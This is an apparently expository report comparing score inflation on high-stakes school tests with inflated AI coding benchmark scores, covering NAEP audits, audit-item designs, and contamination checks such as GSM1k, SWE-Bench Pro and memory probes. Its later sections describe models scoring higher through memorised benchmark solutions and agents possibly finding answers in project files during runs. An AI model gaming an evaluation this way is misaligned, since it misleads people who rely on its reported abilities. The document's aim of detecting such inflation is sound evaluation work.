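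Klein and colleagues had become suspicious of TAAS after giving three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Pupils who did well on TAAS tended to do well on the other tests. For example, the correlation between TAAS mathematics and another mathematics test was 0.46 for individual pupils, but it was 0.02 for school averages. Averages usually correlate more strongly than individual scores, because individual errors partly cancel. Correlations among the three other tests did rise, from about 0.55 for pupils to between 0.71 and 0.88 for schools.

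One possible explanation is that some schools prepared pupils for TAAS much more intensively than others, which changed how the schools ranked but mostly preserved the ranking of pupils within each school. Twenty schools are too few to be sure, because a correlation of 0.02 in a sample that small is compatible with a true correlation as high as about 0.46. The schools also were not representative of Texas, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalize to the rest of the state.

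Motivation is harder to check in Texas than in the 1991 experiment, since nobody gave a parallel form of TAAS without consequences. Klein and colleagues argue that any lack of effort on NAEP should be about the same every year, so it should not bias the gain. This is nearly right, but constant low effort does shrink the gain somewhat. If a fifth of pupils never try and the rest improve by 10 points, the average rises by only 8. For a gain to look a sixth of its true size, five sixths of the pupils would have to ignore the test in both years. Constant low effort therefore can't explain the largest differences between state tests and NAEP, although a steady decline in effort could contribute.

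A more serious objection is that TAAS and NAEP tested different things. Texas based TAAS on the state's curriculum, while a national panel agreed on NAEP's content. Texas teachers could have taught the state curriculum better without raising pupils' NAEP scores much. Klein and colleagues did not compare the two tests' questions in detail.

Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, examined why scores improved faster on TAAS, the Texas state test, than on NAEP, the national one. He found that several prominent differences between the tests did not account for this. For instance, NAEP has questions that require written answers and lets pupils use calculators or rulers on many others. Differences in skills and format explained the faster improvement on TAAS among fourth-graders, but not among eighth-graders.

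The fourth-grade result does not rule out inflation in TAAS scores, because reallocation towards the skills in TAAS would produce the same pattern. Comparing scores also cannot show whether the skills that only NAEP tests matter to the conclusion people want to draw. Item-level evidence of the kind Jacob used can show where the two tests differ, so that users of the scores at least know which differences they need to judge.

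### New York's response

New York reported one of the largest discrepancies. In the first three years of its testing programme, the state's average score in eighth-grade mathematics rose nearly seven times as much as its NAEP average did in the four-year period that included them, or about nine times as fast per year.

Such ratios are large partly because the gain on NAEP was small. A gain of 0.21 SD on a state test is seven times a gain of 0.03 SD on NAEP, but a sampling error of 0.03 SD could double the NAEP gain or erase it. The difference between the two gains, in SD, is more stable and corresponds to inflation.

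According to Koretz and colleagues, New York's education commissioner and the head of the state's education board said publicly that the state's test results were misleading. They promised to make the tests less predictable and supported research on score inflation, including trials that placed unfamiliar questions in the state tests.

### Allowing for error in the audit test

Kentucky, Texas and New York drew attention because their gains were remarkable, so they may not be typical. In *Two Watches*, Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) compared state tests with NAEP across all 50 states and Washington, D.C., from 2009 to 2024.

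NAEP tests reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8, usually every two years. For each subject, grade and state, the researchers compared the change in the NAEP average with the change on the state's own test. They dropped any period in which a state had altered its test or pass marks, because the scores would not be comparable. Only 17% of state trends were comparable between 2013 and 2015, when many states adopted new tests. The main analysis contains 628 pairs of trends. It also leaves out 2019 to 2022, because of the pandemic and because that interval lasted three years.

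Both trends contain error. NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils for each state, subject and grade, so a state's average depends partly on which pupils happen to be in the sample. Let δ stand for a true change, d for the observed change and e for the error, with N for NAEP and T for the state test:

d_N = δ_N + e_N

d_T = δ_T + e_T

Across states, the true changes have averages γ_N and γ_T, variances τ_N and τ_T, and a covariance τ_NT, which measures how far they rise and fall together. If σ_N is the variance of NAEP's error, then:

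Bias of the state trend = γ_T − γ_N

Reliability of the NAEP trend = τ_N / (τ_N + σ_N)

True correlation = τ_NT / √(τ_N × τ_T)

The researchers can't observe each state's true change, but they can estimate the variance of the true changes across states. Observed changes vary partly because states really differ and partly because of sampling error. NAEP's published standard errors indicate how much variation sampling error should produce, and the remaining variation reflects real differences.

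Scores rose by an average of 0.060 SD every two years on state tests and 0.014 SD on NAEP, so the bias was about 0.045 SD. Since 2015 the bias has been 0.049 SD, with states reporting average gains of 0.041 SD while NAEP scores fell by 0.008 SD. Jacob found a bias of about 0.08 SD in four states in the 1990s, as did Ho in 26 states between 2003 and 2005. The bias seems to have shrunk by nearly half since those studies, though their figures come from selected states and years.

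The bias also varied widely between periods. It was 0.056 SD in 2009–11, almost exactly zero in 2011–13 and 0.052 SD in 2022–24. It reversed during the pandemic, when state test scores fell slightly more than NAEP scores. A steady gain of 0.05 SD every two years therefore poorly describes any particular state, and multiplying it over decades would be unwise, particularly since states keep replacing their tests.

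"Bias" here means only that the state trend is too high as an estimate of the NAEP trend. Reardon and colleagues do not attribute it to any one cause. Score inflation would produce it, but so would real improvement in skills that a state's test covers but NAEP does not.

NAEP trends were much less reliable than their reputation might suggest. Their reliability was 0.49, which means about half of the variation in states' observed two-year changes was sampling error. Since 2015, reliability was only 0.38. The typical error in one state's change was 0.044 SD, almost the same as the average bias. A two-year comparison in a single state therefore cannot reveal inflation of ordinary size, but the average of several hundred comparisons can. Kentucky's gap of three quarters of an SD was far too large for sampling error to explain.

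The true correlation between the two trends is less certain. In the main results it was 0.47 for the whole period and 0.61 since 2015. Both figures depend on the assumption that state trends contain almost no error beyond what the researchers could measure, which gives the trends a reliability of 0.99. This is almost certainly too high, because each year's test has different questions and the state puts the new scores on the old scale using a limited number of questions that both tests share. A different choice of shared questions would have given a slightly different result, and testing every pupil in the state does not reduce this error.

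Reardon and colleagues could not find published estimates of the error for state tests, so they tried a range of values. The calculation for the period since 2015 shows why it matters. With no additional error, the correlation is:

0.00168 / √(0.00101 × 0.00746) = 0.61

With the largest error they considered plausible, more of the variation in state trends is noise, and the estimated variance of the true changes falls from 0.00746 to 0.00369. The correlation becomes:

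0.00168 / √(0.00100 × 0.00369) = 0.87

This is the source of the range of 0.6 to 0.9 in the paper's introduction. At 0.61, states that improve unusually fast on one test often make ordinary gains on the other. At 0.87, mostly the same states improve on both tests, and the results differ mainly in how much they improve. The estimate of bias hardly changes, because random error in the state trends averages out.

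The paper also compares methods of estimating a state's true change on NAEP. The table gives each method's typical error, in SD, for the whole period.

| Estimate of the true NAEP change | Typical error |
|---|---|
| The change on the state test, unadjusted | 0.091 |
| The change on the state test, minus the average bias | 0.079 |
| The observed change on NAEP | 0.044 |
| A prediction from the state test, pulled towards the NAEP average | 0.032 |
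| A prediction from both tests | 0.026 |

The prediction from the state test works as follows. The researchers measure how far a state's gain is from the average gain on state tests, keep only the part of this distance that usually carries over to NAEP, and add it to the average NAEP gain:

Predicted change = γ_N + [τ_NT / (τ_T + σ_T)] × (d_T − γ_T)

Here σ_T is the variance of the error in the state trend. With the estimates for the whole period, the fraction in square brackets is about 0.19. If a state's own test rises by 0.20 SD, the predicted change on NAEP is 0.014 + 0.19 × (0.20 − 0.060), or about 0.04 SD, which is about a fifth of the reported gain.

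A biased state test can predict the NAEP trend more accurately than NAEP itself, mainly because true NAEP changes differ little between states, with an SD of about 0.036. Guessing the national average for every state, without using the state tests, would already give a typical error of 0.036 SD, smaller than NAEP's 0.044. Using the state test reduces the error only a little further, to 0.032. The averages in the formula come from NAEP, so state tests can supplement the NAEP audit but cannot replace it.

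### Lax security or high stakes

Phelps accepts that scores become inflated but disputes the cause. In the Nonpartisan Education Review, he argues that lax security, which makes cheating easier, accounts for the larger cases. He says experiments on coaching have consistently found only modest effects, much too small to explain the inflation Koretz describes. In another comment there, he faults studies by Koretz, Hamilton and Jennings for failing to control for differences in how the tests were given and what they contained.

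The criticism is partly valid for comparisons with NAEP. Texas teachers gave TAAS to their own pupils, while NAEP used trained administrators. The two tests differed in security as well as stakes, so we cannot tell from a difference in gains which mattered more. Texas used new questions every year, so teachers could not simply drill pupils on last year's answers, but they could still have helped pupils during the test.

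Research on coaching is weaker evidence for Phelps's position than it first appears. Koretz and colleagues acknowledge that many studies of coaching for the SAT, a college admissions test, have found smaller effects than the inflation in schools. But a few weeks of coaching outside school is a different process from rearranging a year of lessons around a test, so it tells us little about the effect of preparation in schools. Koretz and colleagues also consider the coaching studies weaker, because many compare pupils who chose coaching with pupils who did not and then try to adjust for the differences between them.

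Kentucky teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) gave an account closer to Koretz's. They credited the first gains in their schools much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge. Teachers who had cheated were unlikely to admit it, so the survey cannot rule out cheating. It does show that many teachers thought legitimate preparation was enough to raise scores without a matching rise in knowledge.

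The best evidence on whether teachers cheated comes from the parallel form in the 1991 experiment. Researchers gave pupils different questions a few weeks after the official paper, and the pupils did equally well. They should have done worse if teachers had leaked the official questions or corrected pupils' answers. But pupils in the same district scored about 15 percentile points lower in mathematics on tests with different content or formats, which is the kind of drop that narrow preparation produces. Only about 135 pupils took the parallel form, and they were better at mathematics than the district's pupils in general, so the result is weak evidence about how much cheating went on in other classrooms and no evidence about Texas or Kentucky.

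## Checking coding benchmarks against new or private tasks

When Koretz and colleagues gave pupils the old Test C in 1990, they could be fairly sure that nobody had prepared for it. Researchers can't assume this when they give an AI model a published benchmark, because the model's training data may include the tasks. To make an audit test for a coding agent, they have to find or write tasks that the training data cannot contain.

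To check coding benchmarks for inflated scores, researchers have written new tasks to match the old ones, collected tasks published after a model's training data ends, used code that was never public, and altered old tasks so that a memorised answer no longer fits. A lower score on the unfamiliar tasks can have causes other than inflation, and these causes depend on the method used.

### Newly written twins

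The closest equivalent of a parallel form is a *twin*, a new set of tasks with the same subject, format and intended difficulty as an old benchmark. The writers cannot guarantee that the new tasks are equally hard, so the value of a twin depends on how well they check the difficulty.

The best-known twin of a public benchmark covers school arithmetic rather than code. For years, AI developers compared models on GSM8K, a public set of word problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI. They matched the two sets on the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers, and checked that people solved both at about the same rate. People who were shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem found the odd one out about 22%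 of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

Some models scored as much as 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K problems. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. Those that assigned higher probabilities to the GSM8K text tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. Memorisation therefore probably contributed to the drops, although even models with large drops could solve many of the new problems.

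A new test as similar to the original as GSM1k is to GSM8K can miss some inflation, as the parallel form of Test B did in the 1991 experiment. A model trained on thousands of problems in the style of GSM8K might do equally well on GSM1k but worse on arithmetic in any other form. Equal scores on the two tests are good evidence that the model did not memorise the questions, but not that it wasn't coached in the style they share.

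Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, set out how to test whether a twin is similar enough. They worked with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly, and wrote new questions to match its section on common misconceptions. They called the result a *retrospective held-out set*, because it does the job of questions that the makers of TruthfulQA could have kept back in the first place. It had to pass four checks:

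- Models trained before TruthfulQA's release should score about the same on both sets.
- The meanings of the questions, represented as lists of numbers, should differ no more between the sets than between two random halves of the combined questions.
- A program trained to tell the sets apart should do no better than chance.
- People should be unable to pick out a new question from a group of old ones.

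The check with older models serves the same purpose as the two extra districts in the 1991 experiment. After the new set passed this check, Haimes and colleagues gave both sets to 20 models. Some scored up to 16 percentage points higher on the public questions than on the new ones.

Two sets of questions can pass these checks and still differ in difficulty. With few questions, a real difference can easily go undetected. Models from before TruthfulQA were also much weaker than the ones being tested, and two questions that are equally hard for a weak model may not be equally hard for a strong one.

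A twin of SWE-bench would take more work to build, because it would need new faults in the same projects, fixes of similar size and new tests for every task. Some developers have written new coding tasks without trying to match an old benchmark. DeepSWE, for example, has 113 tasks written from scratch for active open-source projects, along with hidden checks, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE*. A model cannot have memorised a project's fix for one of these tasks, because the project never had the task. But the difference between a model's SWE-bench and DeepSWE scores would be a poor measure of inflation, because the two benchmarks were never meant to be equally hard.

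### Tasks newer than the training data

Collecting recent tasks takes less work than writing new ones. LiveCodeBench, which Jain, Han and colleagues introduced in 2024, gathers problems from programming contests and records when each was published. Researchers can then compare a model's results on problems published before and after its training data ends. One of DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on problems from the website LeetCode published from about September 2023 onwards, shortly before the model's release, than on earlier ones. Jain and colleagues took this as a sign that the model's training data included earlier problems.

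This design holds constant the source of the problems and the way of scoring them. It does not control for changes over time, since contest organisers may simply have set harder problems that autumn. A second model with a different training date helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose model A's training data ends in June. It solves 60% of problems from the first half of the year and 45% from the second half. Model B's training data includes the whole year, and it solves 55% and 50%. Model B was equally likely to have seen both halves, so its fall suggests that the later problems are about 5 points harder:

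Estimated inflation for A = (60 − 45) − (55 − 50) = 10 points

The calculation assumes that the harder problems affect both models equally. Looking for a sudden drop in scores at the date the training data ends is also better than comparing two long periods, because difficulty is likely to change more gradually.

SWE-rebench applies the same idea to software repair. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) built software that continually turns new issues from public Python projects into dated tasks. Their early results show that scores can also vary for reasons other than memorisation. GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on tasks from March and April 2025 than on tasks from January and February. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the drop, because OpenAI says the model's training data ends in June 2024, before either set of tasks.

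Relying on dates has other weaknesses. Developers often continue to train a model after collecting most of its data, so the published cutoff date may not cover everything it has learned. A new issue can also repeat an old one from another project. Recent tasks may depend on new versions of programming libraries. A model that fails because it doesn't know a new version lacks relevant knowledge, but its earlier score wasn't necessarily inflated.

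A task published after one model's training cutoff may be in a newer model's training data, so maintainers have to keep adding tasks. Because the set of tasks changes, scores from different months are not directly comparable.

### Code that was never public

Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, combined public and private code in one benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's 1,865 tasks, which come from 41 codebases and are divided into three parts.

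| Part | Tasks | Source | Are the tasks public? | Are scores published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Yes | Yes |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | No | No |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases bought from startups | No | Yes |

The tasks are larger than those in SWE-bench. The reference solutions average 107 lines of code across four files, and Deng and colleagues excluded changes of only a few lines. They also added written requirements to each task and gave the agent any function or class names that the tests expected. This should reduce the number of correct solutions that fail because of an unstated detail.

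The open-source projects all have *copyleft* licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code, but there are signs that it has not fully worked. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points to footnotes in two model announcements. OpenAI mentioned evidence of memorisation beside GPT-5.5's score on the public tasks, and when it released Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that its own checks had flagged some SWE-bench Pro problems.

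The held-out part is the closest match to the public part, because Scale chose both from open-source projects under the same rules. If a model scored much higher on the public tasks than on the held-out ones, its developer might have tuned it to the public tasks or trained it on their solutions. But the code behind the held-out tasks is also on the internet, so a model could have seen it in training, and the comparison could miss any inflation that resulted. Scale is keeping this part for future checks and does not put its results on the public leaderboards.

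We have to use the commercial part for published scores on unfamiliar code. The table shows the four models that Scale ran on both the public and commercial parts with the same harness, mini-swe-agent. The public scores are from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. The commercial scores are from Morph, which sells tools for coding agents and copied Scale's commercial leaderboard in September 2026. We calculated the margin for each gap between public and commercial scores by combining the two published 95% margins, assuming the errors are independent.

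| Model | Public score (%) | Commercial score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5 ± 3.1 | 51.5 ± 5.5 | 10.0 ± 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 59.1 ± 3.6 | 43.4 ± 6.0 | 15.7 ± 7.0 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0 ± 3.6 | 44.7 ± 6.1 | 10.3 ± 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9 ± 3.6 | 47.1 ± 6.1 | 4.8 ± 7.1 |

All four models scored lower on the commercial code, by about 10 points on average. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap is small enough that it could be sampling error.

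Gaps for older models are less trustworthy because Scale AI changed the conditions of its runs. At launch, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the commercial ones, a gap of 8.2 points. GPT-5 later reached 36.3% on an early *SWE-Bench Pro* public leaderboard, which allowed agents 250 turns and set no spending limit. Its public score is now 41.8%, while the copied commercial leaderboard still shows 14.9%. Subtracting one from the other gives a gap of about 27 points, more than three times the original.

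The public score of 41.8% was also measured at a higher reasoning setting than the commercial score of 14.9%. The setting makes little difference to the commercial score, which Deng and colleagues report as 15.7% at the higher setting. The gap grew mostly because of rerunning the public tasks under new conditions.

### Harder code or unfamiliar code

Even when the conditions match, the commercial tasks may be harder. Public and commercial tasks come from different codebases, and difficulty varies a lot between codebases. Scale AI found that every model resolved fewer than 10% of the tasks from some projects, while some models resolved more than half from others. Scores also varied by programming language. If a few of the 18 startups have difficult codebases, the commercial score could be lower even if the public score isn't inflated.

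Commercial code may also be harder to work with than open-source code, which has to make sense to strangers who want to contribute. A startup's engineers can ask one another how something works, so they have less need to write it down. Deng and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the difficulty of navigating company codebases.

Faulty tests may also have affected the public score. Ganhotra reports that OpenAI judged about 30% of the public tasks to be broken, but that audit did not cover the commercial tasks. And some agents may have found answers in a project's files during the run.

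The best way to separate difficulty from familiarity would be to give both sets of tasks to people who have seen neither, such as experienced programmers. An older model can partly substitute for them. GPT-4o came out in 2024, before the benchmark existed, so its developer could not have tuned it to these tasks. It scored 4.9% on the public tasks and 3.6% on the commercial ones. But a model that fails nearly every task cannot score much lower, so we can infer little from this small gap about how much harder the commercial tasks are for a strong model.

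If the commercial tasks were harder by the same amount for every model, strong models should all lose about the same number of points. But GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 7 points on the public tasks and trailed it by 4 on the commercial ones. GPT-5.4 may have benefited more from familiarity with the public code, much as some Texas schools seemed to have prepared for TAAS more intensively than others. It may also be weaker in the languages that startups use, and the margins of error are wide enough that part of the reversal could be luck.

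Some familiarity is also useful in real work. A model that has read all of a public project's code may be better at fixing new bugs in it, just as an engineer with years of experience on the project would be. For someone who maintains that project, this advantage is real ability, and only the recall of specific solutions inflates the score. A company that wants an agent for its private code would get no such benefit, so the commercial score is a better guide for it.

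Smaller private benchmarks have the same problem with difficulty, and their scores depend more on which tasks were chosen. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark of ten tasks from private codebases that the company licensed from other firms. It scored 640 attempts by eight combinations of model and harness, an average of eight attempts per task for each combination. The top-ranked combination, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. Repeating the attempts shows how reliably an agent solves those ten tasks, but ten tasks are a very small sample of company software.

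Private tasks work better as an audit when someone other than the developer holds them. Ganhotra objects that AI companies now announce scores on internal benchmarks that outsiders cannot inspect. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one called Expert-SWE, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not publish the benchmark's contents or any results for competitors' models. Even if such tasks are absent from the training data, the developer can use them to choose between versions of a model.

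Audits can also fall behind new model releases. According to Morph, developers have since reported scores on the public tasks as high as 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5. Scale's commercial leaderboard had no entry for that model when Morph last checked it in late September 2026, so nobody could calculate the gap between its public and commercial scores.

### Altered versions of old tasks

Altering an old task keeps the codebase and most of the original problem, so the two versions are easier to match than tasks from different projects. A researcher can change the task's surface details or its answer.

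A surface change to the Django username bug might rename the two username checks, move them to another file and describe the fault in different words. The correct fix would still be to replace `$` with `\Z`. An agent that had memorised only the file and line numbers would have to search for the fault. But an agent might still recognise the bug and recall the fix, so an unchanged score does not rule out memorisation.

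Changing the answer is a stricter check. The researcher could keep the original fault but also require Django to reject names that end in a full stop. An agent that copies the published fix would fail the new tests, and the researcher could see the copied fix in its edit. But the added requirement might also make the task harder for an agent with no memory of the original.

In *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024) used an AI model to rewrite problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises, and tested 51 models on the results. Performance fell by 39.4% on average. But some of the rewritten problems were deliberately harder or combined two exercises, so a large part of the fall would have happened even if no model had ever seen HumanEval.

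A researcher can estimate how much harder an alteration makes tasks, apart from its effect on recall, by making the same kind of change to tasks that the model cannot have memorised. Suppose renaming functions and files lowers a model's score from 70% to 58% on an old benchmark, and from 50% to 46% on tasks newer than its training data. Renaming seems to lower the score by about 4 points because it makes code harder to read. The other 8 points lost on the old benchmark may come from answers that the model could no longer recall.

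### Testing a model's memory

Researchers can also look for memorisation directly. In February 2026, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

For each task, GPT-5 received the label, the issue text, the reference solution and the tests. It then had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce details of the task. It could change its instructions, rephrase its questions, write the opening words of the other model's reply, and adjust its approach based on what had worked. After each turn, another AI model judged how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong".

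GPT-5 had access to the solution, so its questions could have revealed the answer. OpenAI therefore used another AI judge to check the strong cases for such leaks, and staff reviewed the examples it published. Each of the three models reproduced a reference solution or details of the task text for at least some tasks.

Of the published examples, Gemini's is the most convincing because it reproduced the username fix from little more than the task's label. GPT-5.2 received a label and part of an issue title, which said that Django should not query its database when the username is missing. It responded with the exact condition the project had added, including a check for a missing password that was not in the hint.

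OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's response as the exact reference solution, but the model put the new condition a few lines too early. In the real fix, Django first checks whether the username has arrived under another name, such as an email address. Putting the condition before that step could make a site that identifies users by email reject valid logins. GPT-5.2 had clearly seen something close to the fix, but the version it remembered might not have passed the tests.

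Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code that a fix had removed from Astropy, a software library for astronomers. Those lines were in Astropy's public code before the fix, and an agent working on the task can read them in the code it starts with. The model could also read in the question that the fix stopped an automatic conversion. The quotation is good evidence that the model had trained on Astropy's code but weaker evidence that it had seen the solution.

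OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases. No model reproduced a complete reference solution word for word. The copyleft licences may have helped, but SWE-bench Pro is also newer, and fewer people have discussed its tasks online.

### From exposure to inflation

Proof that a model has seen some tasks does not tell us how much higher its score is as a result. Let c be the share of the benchmark that the model has seen, s its success rate on those tasks, and s₀ the success rate it would have had on the same tasks without seeing them. Then:

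Inflation = c(s − s₀)

Suppose a model has seen 200 of 500 tasks, so c is 0.4, and it solves 90% of those 200. If it could have solved 80% of them without having seen them, its total score is inflated by 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. If it could have solved only 30%, the inflation is 0.4 × 60 = 24 points, but a memory probe would give the same result in both cases.

Probes do not measure c very well either. A model may have seen a task without being able to recite it, and questioning may fail to bring out knowledge that would still help it solve the task. OpenAI published examples of strong contamination but did not count the tasks affected. None of the three models it questioned was a reasoning model, so the results may not apply to the models that usually set the records.

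Comparing a model's success on tasks it seems to have seen with its success on other tasks is likely to overstate how much familiarity inflates its score. Common programming problems appear often in training data and also tend to be easy, so a model would probably do better on them even if the exact exercises had been removed from that data. Riddell, Ni and Cohan made a similar comparison in 2024 with HumanEval and another set of short exercises. Ganhotra reports that performance on the exercises most and least similar to the training data differed by between 32% and 62.5%.

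OpenAI came closer to estimating the effect on the score by looking at tasks that should have been almost impossible to solve. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1 or 4.2, which the model had apparently learned from the project's release notes.

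For tasks like these, s₀ should be close to zero, because an agent is unlikely to guess a name it hasn't been given. If contamination explained all 31 successes, it would have added 31/500, or 6.2 percentage points, to GPT-5.2's score on SWE-bench Verified. That figure would be too high if some of the 31 were lucky guesses, as they may have been. The figure also leaves out any ordinary tasks that the model solved only because it had memorized the fix. Estimating their effect requires tasks of similar difficulty that the model has not seen.

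## Placing unfamiliar questions inside the school test

A gap between scores on two separate tests can look like inflation even when it has other causes. Koretz and Béguin proposed removing some of these causes by putting the unfamiliar questions inside the high-stakes test. The same pupils then answer both kinds of question under the same conditions, with the same reason to do well. Hidden tests work similarly in a coding task, since they check the same piece of work as the visible tests.

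Koretz and Béguin call such a test a *self-monitoring assessment* and the unfamiliar questions *audit items*. A state that used this kind of test could check its scores in any grade and any year, instead of waiting for NAEP. Teachers who expected some unfamiliar questions would also have less reason to drill the familiar ones. Koretz and Béguin consider it impractical to make the whole test unfamiliar every year, because that would take a great deal of question writing and make it hard to compare one year's scores with the next.

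### Choosing the audit items

A *content audit item* covers important material that the test leaves out. For example, if a state expects pupils to rotate and enlarge shapes on a grid but its test only ever requires rotation, a question on enlargement would be a content audit item.

A *style audit item* covers tested material in an unfamiliar way. Koretz and colleagues suggest that if past questions on Pythagoras's theorem always had whole-number answers, pupils could be given a calculator and a triangle whose missing side is not a whole number. Memorising the ratio 3:4:5 would not help them find it.

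Before writing either kind, designers have to decide what the score should describe. After a 2001 law tied consequences to state tests across the country, the board that oversees NAEP set up a panel on using NAEP to check those tests. The panel concluded that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state's test, since the two tests differed in format, difficulty and other ways. Koretz and Béguin object that the panel confused the design of the state test with the domain it was meant to measure. People who use a mathematics score rarely care about the question format, so if a gain disappears when the format changes, the conclusion they drew from it is in doubt.

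Designers next look for the patterns that the audit items must avoid. For New York's mathematics tests, Koretz and colleagues sorted several years of questions by the standard each one tested and listed them by date. Repetition is easy to spot in such a list, but omissions are harder because a designer has to keep in mind everything the state could have tested. The researchers therefore compared New York's standards with those of NAEP and Massachusetts, and found New York's substantially narrower than either.

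New York narrowed the mathematics it tested at several points. Its standards left out some important topics, and its tests skipped some of the standards, including one on solving inequalities by multiplying or dividing by a negative number. Other standards, such as one on the angles formed when a line crosses two parallel lines, were worded so narrowly that they allowed almost no choice of question. The questions often narrowed the material further. Koretz and colleagues chose audit items to address each kind of narrowing, taking most of them from published tests, including NAEP and the state tests of Massachusetts and Pennsylvania.

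Past exam papers show only which patterns teachers could have exploited. To learn which ones they do exploit, Koretz and Béguin recommend reading test-preparation books, surveying teachers and observing lessons. IES's *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions*, a US government grant record, includes a plan to check the scores as well. If schools have prepared for a pattern, gains should be unusually large on the questions that follow it.

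### How coaching can shift the scale

Audit items may be harder than the ordinary questions, so comparing scores on the two is not enough. The usual method of comparing difficulty across years can fail when schools have coached their pupils.

Test makers want a score of 650 to mean the same thing every year, although most of the questions change, so they repeat some questions, called *linking items*, from one year to the next. If pupils do better on the repeated questions than the previous year's pupils did, the test makers conclude that pupils have improved. If pupils do only as well as the previous year's on the repeated questions but better on the rest, the test makers conclude that the new questions are easier.

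The calculation usually relies on *item response theory*, which models the chance that a pupil answers a question correctly. Koretz and Béguin use a common version:

P(correct) = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the pupil's proficiency, β is the question's difficulty, α is how sharply the question separates stronger pupils from weaker ones, and γ is the chance of a lucky guess. Proficiency and difficulty appear only as the difference θ − β, so making every pupil one unit more proficient would have the same effect on the answers as making every question one unit easier. Statisticians call this an *identification problem* because the data fit more than one explanation, and choosing between them requires an extra assumption. Test makers assume that the difficulty of the linking items has not changed.

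Coaching can make this assumption false. Suppose pupils get 60% of the linking items right one year and 70% the next, and that 3 of the 10 extra points come from better mathematics and 7 from coaching. The linking method attributes all 10 to better mathematics, so the scale includes the inflation.

Now suppose that audit items appear for the first time in the second year and pupils get 55% of them right. The gap between the linking items and the audit items is 15 points:

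Gap = difference in difficulty + inflation

For pupils who have prepared for neither kind of question, the audit items might be 8 points harder, which would leave 7 points of inflation, or 15 points harder, which would leave none. One year's results are not enough to tell which is true.

### Five designs

Koretz and Béguin describe five ways to add audit items to a test. These designs differ mainly in whether they provide a *baseline*, a measure of how much the audit items and the regular items differ in difficulty for pupils who have not been coached.

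| Design | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The same audit items from the first year | Gives a baseline before schools have prepared | Designers must predict the patterns, and teachers can get to know the audit items |
| Several sets in the first year, then one set a year in rotation | Gives a baseline and keeps some element of surprise | Needs more audit items |
| Audit items added after two or more years | Can target patterns that schools are known to use | Gives no baseline |
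| One set from the start and another added later | Combines a baseline with targeted items | Takes up space, and the first set must stay uncoached |
| Audit items added later and also given to pupils elsewhere | Can supply a baseline at any time | Depends on pupils in another school system |

With a baseline, researchers can calculate inflation from the change in the gap between linking and audit scores. If the audit items had been in the first year's test, pupils would have scored 60% on the linking items and 52% on the audit items, a gap of 8 points. A later gap of 15 points therefore indicates 7 points of inflation. In practice, researchers can fit the item response model twice, once with each question's difficulty fixed and once with the linking items free to become easier. If the second fits much better, the linking items have become easier relative to the audit items.

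Starting early has a drawback, because many patterns are accidental and appear only after several test papers. An audit that misses them will find no inflation even if there is plenty. Koretz and Béguin think this design best suits a state that has decided in advance to leave something out of the test. To preserve some surprise, the state could give the audit items to only a sample of pupils in the first year.

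Adding audit items later makes them better targeted, but the comparison then misses earlier inflation, which is often large in a test's first few years. Koretz and Béguin still expected this design to be one of the most common.

Pupils elsewhere can supply the missing baseline if they take both the linking items and the audit items without having been coached for either. But their schools have little to gain from taking part, and their curriculum may make some questions easier or harder. The pupils may also try less hard on some kinds of question. Koretz and Béguin know of a high-school trial in which most pupils left the difficult written questions blank. If the audit items required written answers, low effort might widen the gap elsewhere from 8 points to 12. The estimate of inflation in the high-stakes system would then fall from 7 points to 3.

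### Comparing gaps between schools

Researchers without a baseline can still compare schools. If the difference in difficulty, d, is the same everywhere, it cancels when they subtract one school's gap from another's:

(d + I₁) − (d + I₂) = I₁ − I₂

I₁ and I₂ are the inflation in the two schools. This comparison is a *difference-in-differences* and does not require the two kinds of question to be on a common scale.

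| Schools | Ordinary questions | Audit items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores have risen unusually fast | 75% | 57% | 18 points |
| Scores have risen at a typical rate | 68% | 58% | 10 points |

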